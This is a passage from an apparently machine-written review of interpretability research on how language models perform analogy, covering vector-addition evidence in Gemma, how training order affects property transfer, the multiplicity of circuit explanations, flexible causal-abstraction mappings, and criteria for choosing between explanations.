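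Gemma-2-2B gave 7 a probability of 74 percent. Removing the brackets and letters that marked the entities reduced this to 9 percent and made 6 the most likely answer, so the model's success depended a lot on notation. With the original prompt, the Dirichlet energy between counterparts fell in the later layers of both models, while the probability of the right answer rose. The researchers measured this probability at each layer with the logit lens, which converts a layer's activation directly into token scores. Llama models showed a similar pattern, as did Gemma-2-9B on a set of analogies in ordinary language.

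The Gemma models therefore share one signature of the small model's mechanism, but it appears across layers rather than training steps. Many processes could produce this signature. Counterparts play the same role in the prompt, so their activations could become more similar in any model that represents roles, even one that doesn't add a vector. The energy could also fall because the activations of all entities become more alike. Comparing the energy between counterparts with the energy between mismatched entities, such as 3 and 4, would test this second possibility.

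To test vector addition causally, researchers could estimate f from the difference between the activations for 3 and 7 at some layer, add it to the activation for 2, and check whether the model answers 4. For comparison, they could add the difference between the activations for two mismatched entities, scaled to the same length. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and leave such interventions to future work. Their results make vector addition a reasonable hypothesis about Gemma but don't show that Gemma uses it.

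### Analogy through similar features

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, also explain analogy by how representations are arranged, but they use "analogy" differently, to mean inferring that two things that share one property also share another. For example, a model that learns that chairs and sofas are both used for resting, and that sofas are furniture, should conclude that chairs are furniture.

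They analyse a simplified one-layer transformer mathematically. If it learns all three facts together, or the two facts about resting first, the vectors for "chair" and "sofa" come to point in almost the same direction, because both have to produce "resting". Whatever the model learns about sofas then also applies to chairs. But if it learns that chairs are for resting and sofas are furniture before it learns that sofas are for resting, the vectors remain nearly perpendicular. The model then fits all the training facts but does no better than chance on the conclusion that chairs are furniture.

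The table gives success rates for larger models under each training order, with the cosine similarity between the two things' representations in brackets.

| Model | All together | Shared property first | Shared property completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% (0.995) | 100% (0.80) | 0.7% (0.43) |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% (0.82) | 86% (0.80) | 53% (0.64) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% (0.85) | 72% (0.80) | 33% (0.75) |
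| Qwen-3-8B | 84% (0.38) | 75% (0.38) | 34% (0.27) |

GPT-2 learned artificial facts, while the other three models learned facts in ordinary language. The training order had a large effect in every model, as the theory predicts, but the pretrained models didn't fail completely in the last column. Similarity doesn't fully determine success, since Llama did better with the shared property first even though the similarity was slightly lower. For Qwen-3-8B, the researchers used only the strongest fifth of the MLP activations, because the similarities of the full representations differed less between training orders.

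Xu and colleagues changed the training order and observed changes in both similarity and success. This is stronger evidence than a correlation within one model, but they did not change the similarity directly.

The two theories predict different answers from a model. In *Feature Resemblance*, two entities become nearly interchangeable, so the model gives the same answer for both. In Minegishi and colleagues' task, the model has to distinguish counterparts, because the counterpart is the answer. A model that relies on similarity would also transfer a property between entities that share only a surface feature, whereas Gentner's theory requires a shared relation. Xu and colleagues argue that their definition covers proportional analogies if we treat each pair of words as one entity. But their experiments test transfer between single entities, and the models learn the facts in training instead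 of reading them in a prompt.

The studies also seem to disagree about composition, but both results can be true because their models trained on different data. Xu and colleagues find that a model trained on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" can't conclude that A leads to C unless it also trains on "B leads to B". GPT-2 got 99.7 percent of such questions right with this extra fact and none without it. Minegishi and colleagues' model learned composition easily without any such fact, but it had trained on 90 percent of the compositional facts, whereas Xu and colleagues' models saw no examples of composition.

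### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even a perfect score doesn't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated this with networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, for example:

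(x or y) and not (x and y)

(x and not y) or (y and not x)

The researchers first looked for circuits that compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for matching neurons. Both algorithms had mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total.

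When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping.

Some of these explanations don't really conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may contain two working copies, like the heads H1 and H2 in the earlier example. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so it offers few tests of a proposed algorithm. With ABA and ABB prompts, researchers can vary the tokens, the length of the rule and the number of examples, and each variation can rule out some explanations. Still, as Méloux and colleagues point out, anyone who thinks the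 problem disappears in large language models has to show why.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Sutter and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection. The matrix W in distributed alignment search can only rotate activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping. They prove that without the restriction to rotations, any algorithm that solves a task can match any network that solves it, given a few technical assumptions. The most important assumption is that a layer's activations differ for every input, so no information about the prompt is lost.

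Roughly, this works because if the activation identifies the entire prompt, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap and output an activation that produces that answer. Most of the inference then takes place in the mapping rather than in the model.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can also be learned in practice. They used the task about Mary and John and an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the first or the second name appears again. With a flexible non-linear mapping, the algorithm matched even untrained Pythia models with random parameters almost perfectly. It also matched, though less well, fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, a mapping that used an eight-layer network gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training,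 although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

Linear mappings, by contrast, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training followed the model's own. On the task with two pairs of shapes, they matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers. That difference disappeared with a non-linear mapping, so it may not show where the network stores Y₁ and Y₂.

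None of the mappings, even the flexible ones, did much better than 50 percent for an algorithm on the same task that simply stores the first shape. Sutter and colleagues think their mapping network was too small to find the match, even though the theorem implies that one exists.

### Choosing between explanations

The simplest response is to allow only linear mappings. This prevents most of the trouble, but it assumes that models store the relevant variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always do so. They see no principled way to choose a restriction that is loose enough to find the real variables but strict enough to avoid finding ones the model doesn't have.

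Researchers can still measure how much the mapping contributes by running the same search on an untrained copy of the model. Suppose a linear search scores 85 percent on the trained model and 50 percent on the untrained one, while a flexible search scores 99 and 98 percent. The linear search's 85 percent is much better evidence about what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang's random labels serve the same purpose for probes. Dai and colleagues' grid uses only a few linear directions, so this objection applies less to it than to a mapping with thousands of free parameters.

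Another response is to test the mapping on cases that weren't used to find it. The theorem proves only that a perfect mapping exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe the one in their proof as extreme overfitting, with no guarantee that it works on new inputs. But their experiments measured accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, so an ordinary held-out set isn't enough. For ABA and ABB, a researcher could learn the mapping with one set of tokens, then test it with different tokens, longer rules and another prompt format. A harder test would be to predict which new prompts the model will get wrong, as in the studies of unseen behaviour.

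When several explanations pass such tests, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend comparing their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is simplicity, but they distinguish three versions of it: the number of things an explanation assumes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, since it seems wrong to reject a completely different explanation just for using one more neuron.

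Unification is the ability to connect results that would otherwise look unrelated. For results already observed, Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this with

log [P(all results | E) / product of P(each result | E)]

where P(… | E) is the probability of the results if explanation E is true. Suppose E gives each of two results a probability of one half, but implies that they must occur together. The probability of both is then one half instead of one quarter, so the ratio is 2. An account based on roles gains in this way if the same variable explains swaps with ABA, ABB and longer rules, while a separate account of each rule does not.

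They also want explanations to be falsifiable and hard to vary. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log accuracy − complexity

If the role account failed on multiple-choice prompts, a researcher could add an exception for them. An exception that raised the first term by 3 and the second by 10 would make the explanation worse, even though it would fit more of the data.

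Some philosophers would question whether we have to choose a single description. Williams and colleagues would judge descriptions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention, so more than one could pass. This is reasonable when the descriptions are compatible. For instance, Sutter and colleagues tested a version of the shapes algorithm that leaves out the variable Y₂ but still calculates Y₁. This version and the full algorithm can both be true of the same network. The role and distance accounts of ABA, however, give conflicting descriptions of what the same heads carry.

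We could separate the two algorithms by adding an unrelated word after the last two items, so that the prompt ends with "ks ixe um". The missing item still has role A, but "go back two places" now leads to "ixe".

| Value given to the heads | Role account predicts | Distance account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| From the original ABA run | ks | ixe |
| From an ABB run without the extra word | ixe | um |

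If the model answers "ks" before the swap and "ixe" after it, the distance account is wrong about these prompts. If it answers "ixe" before and "um" after, the role account is wrong. Any other combination would probably mean the extra word had disrupted the task, and the researcher would need a different prompt to tell the two accounts apart.
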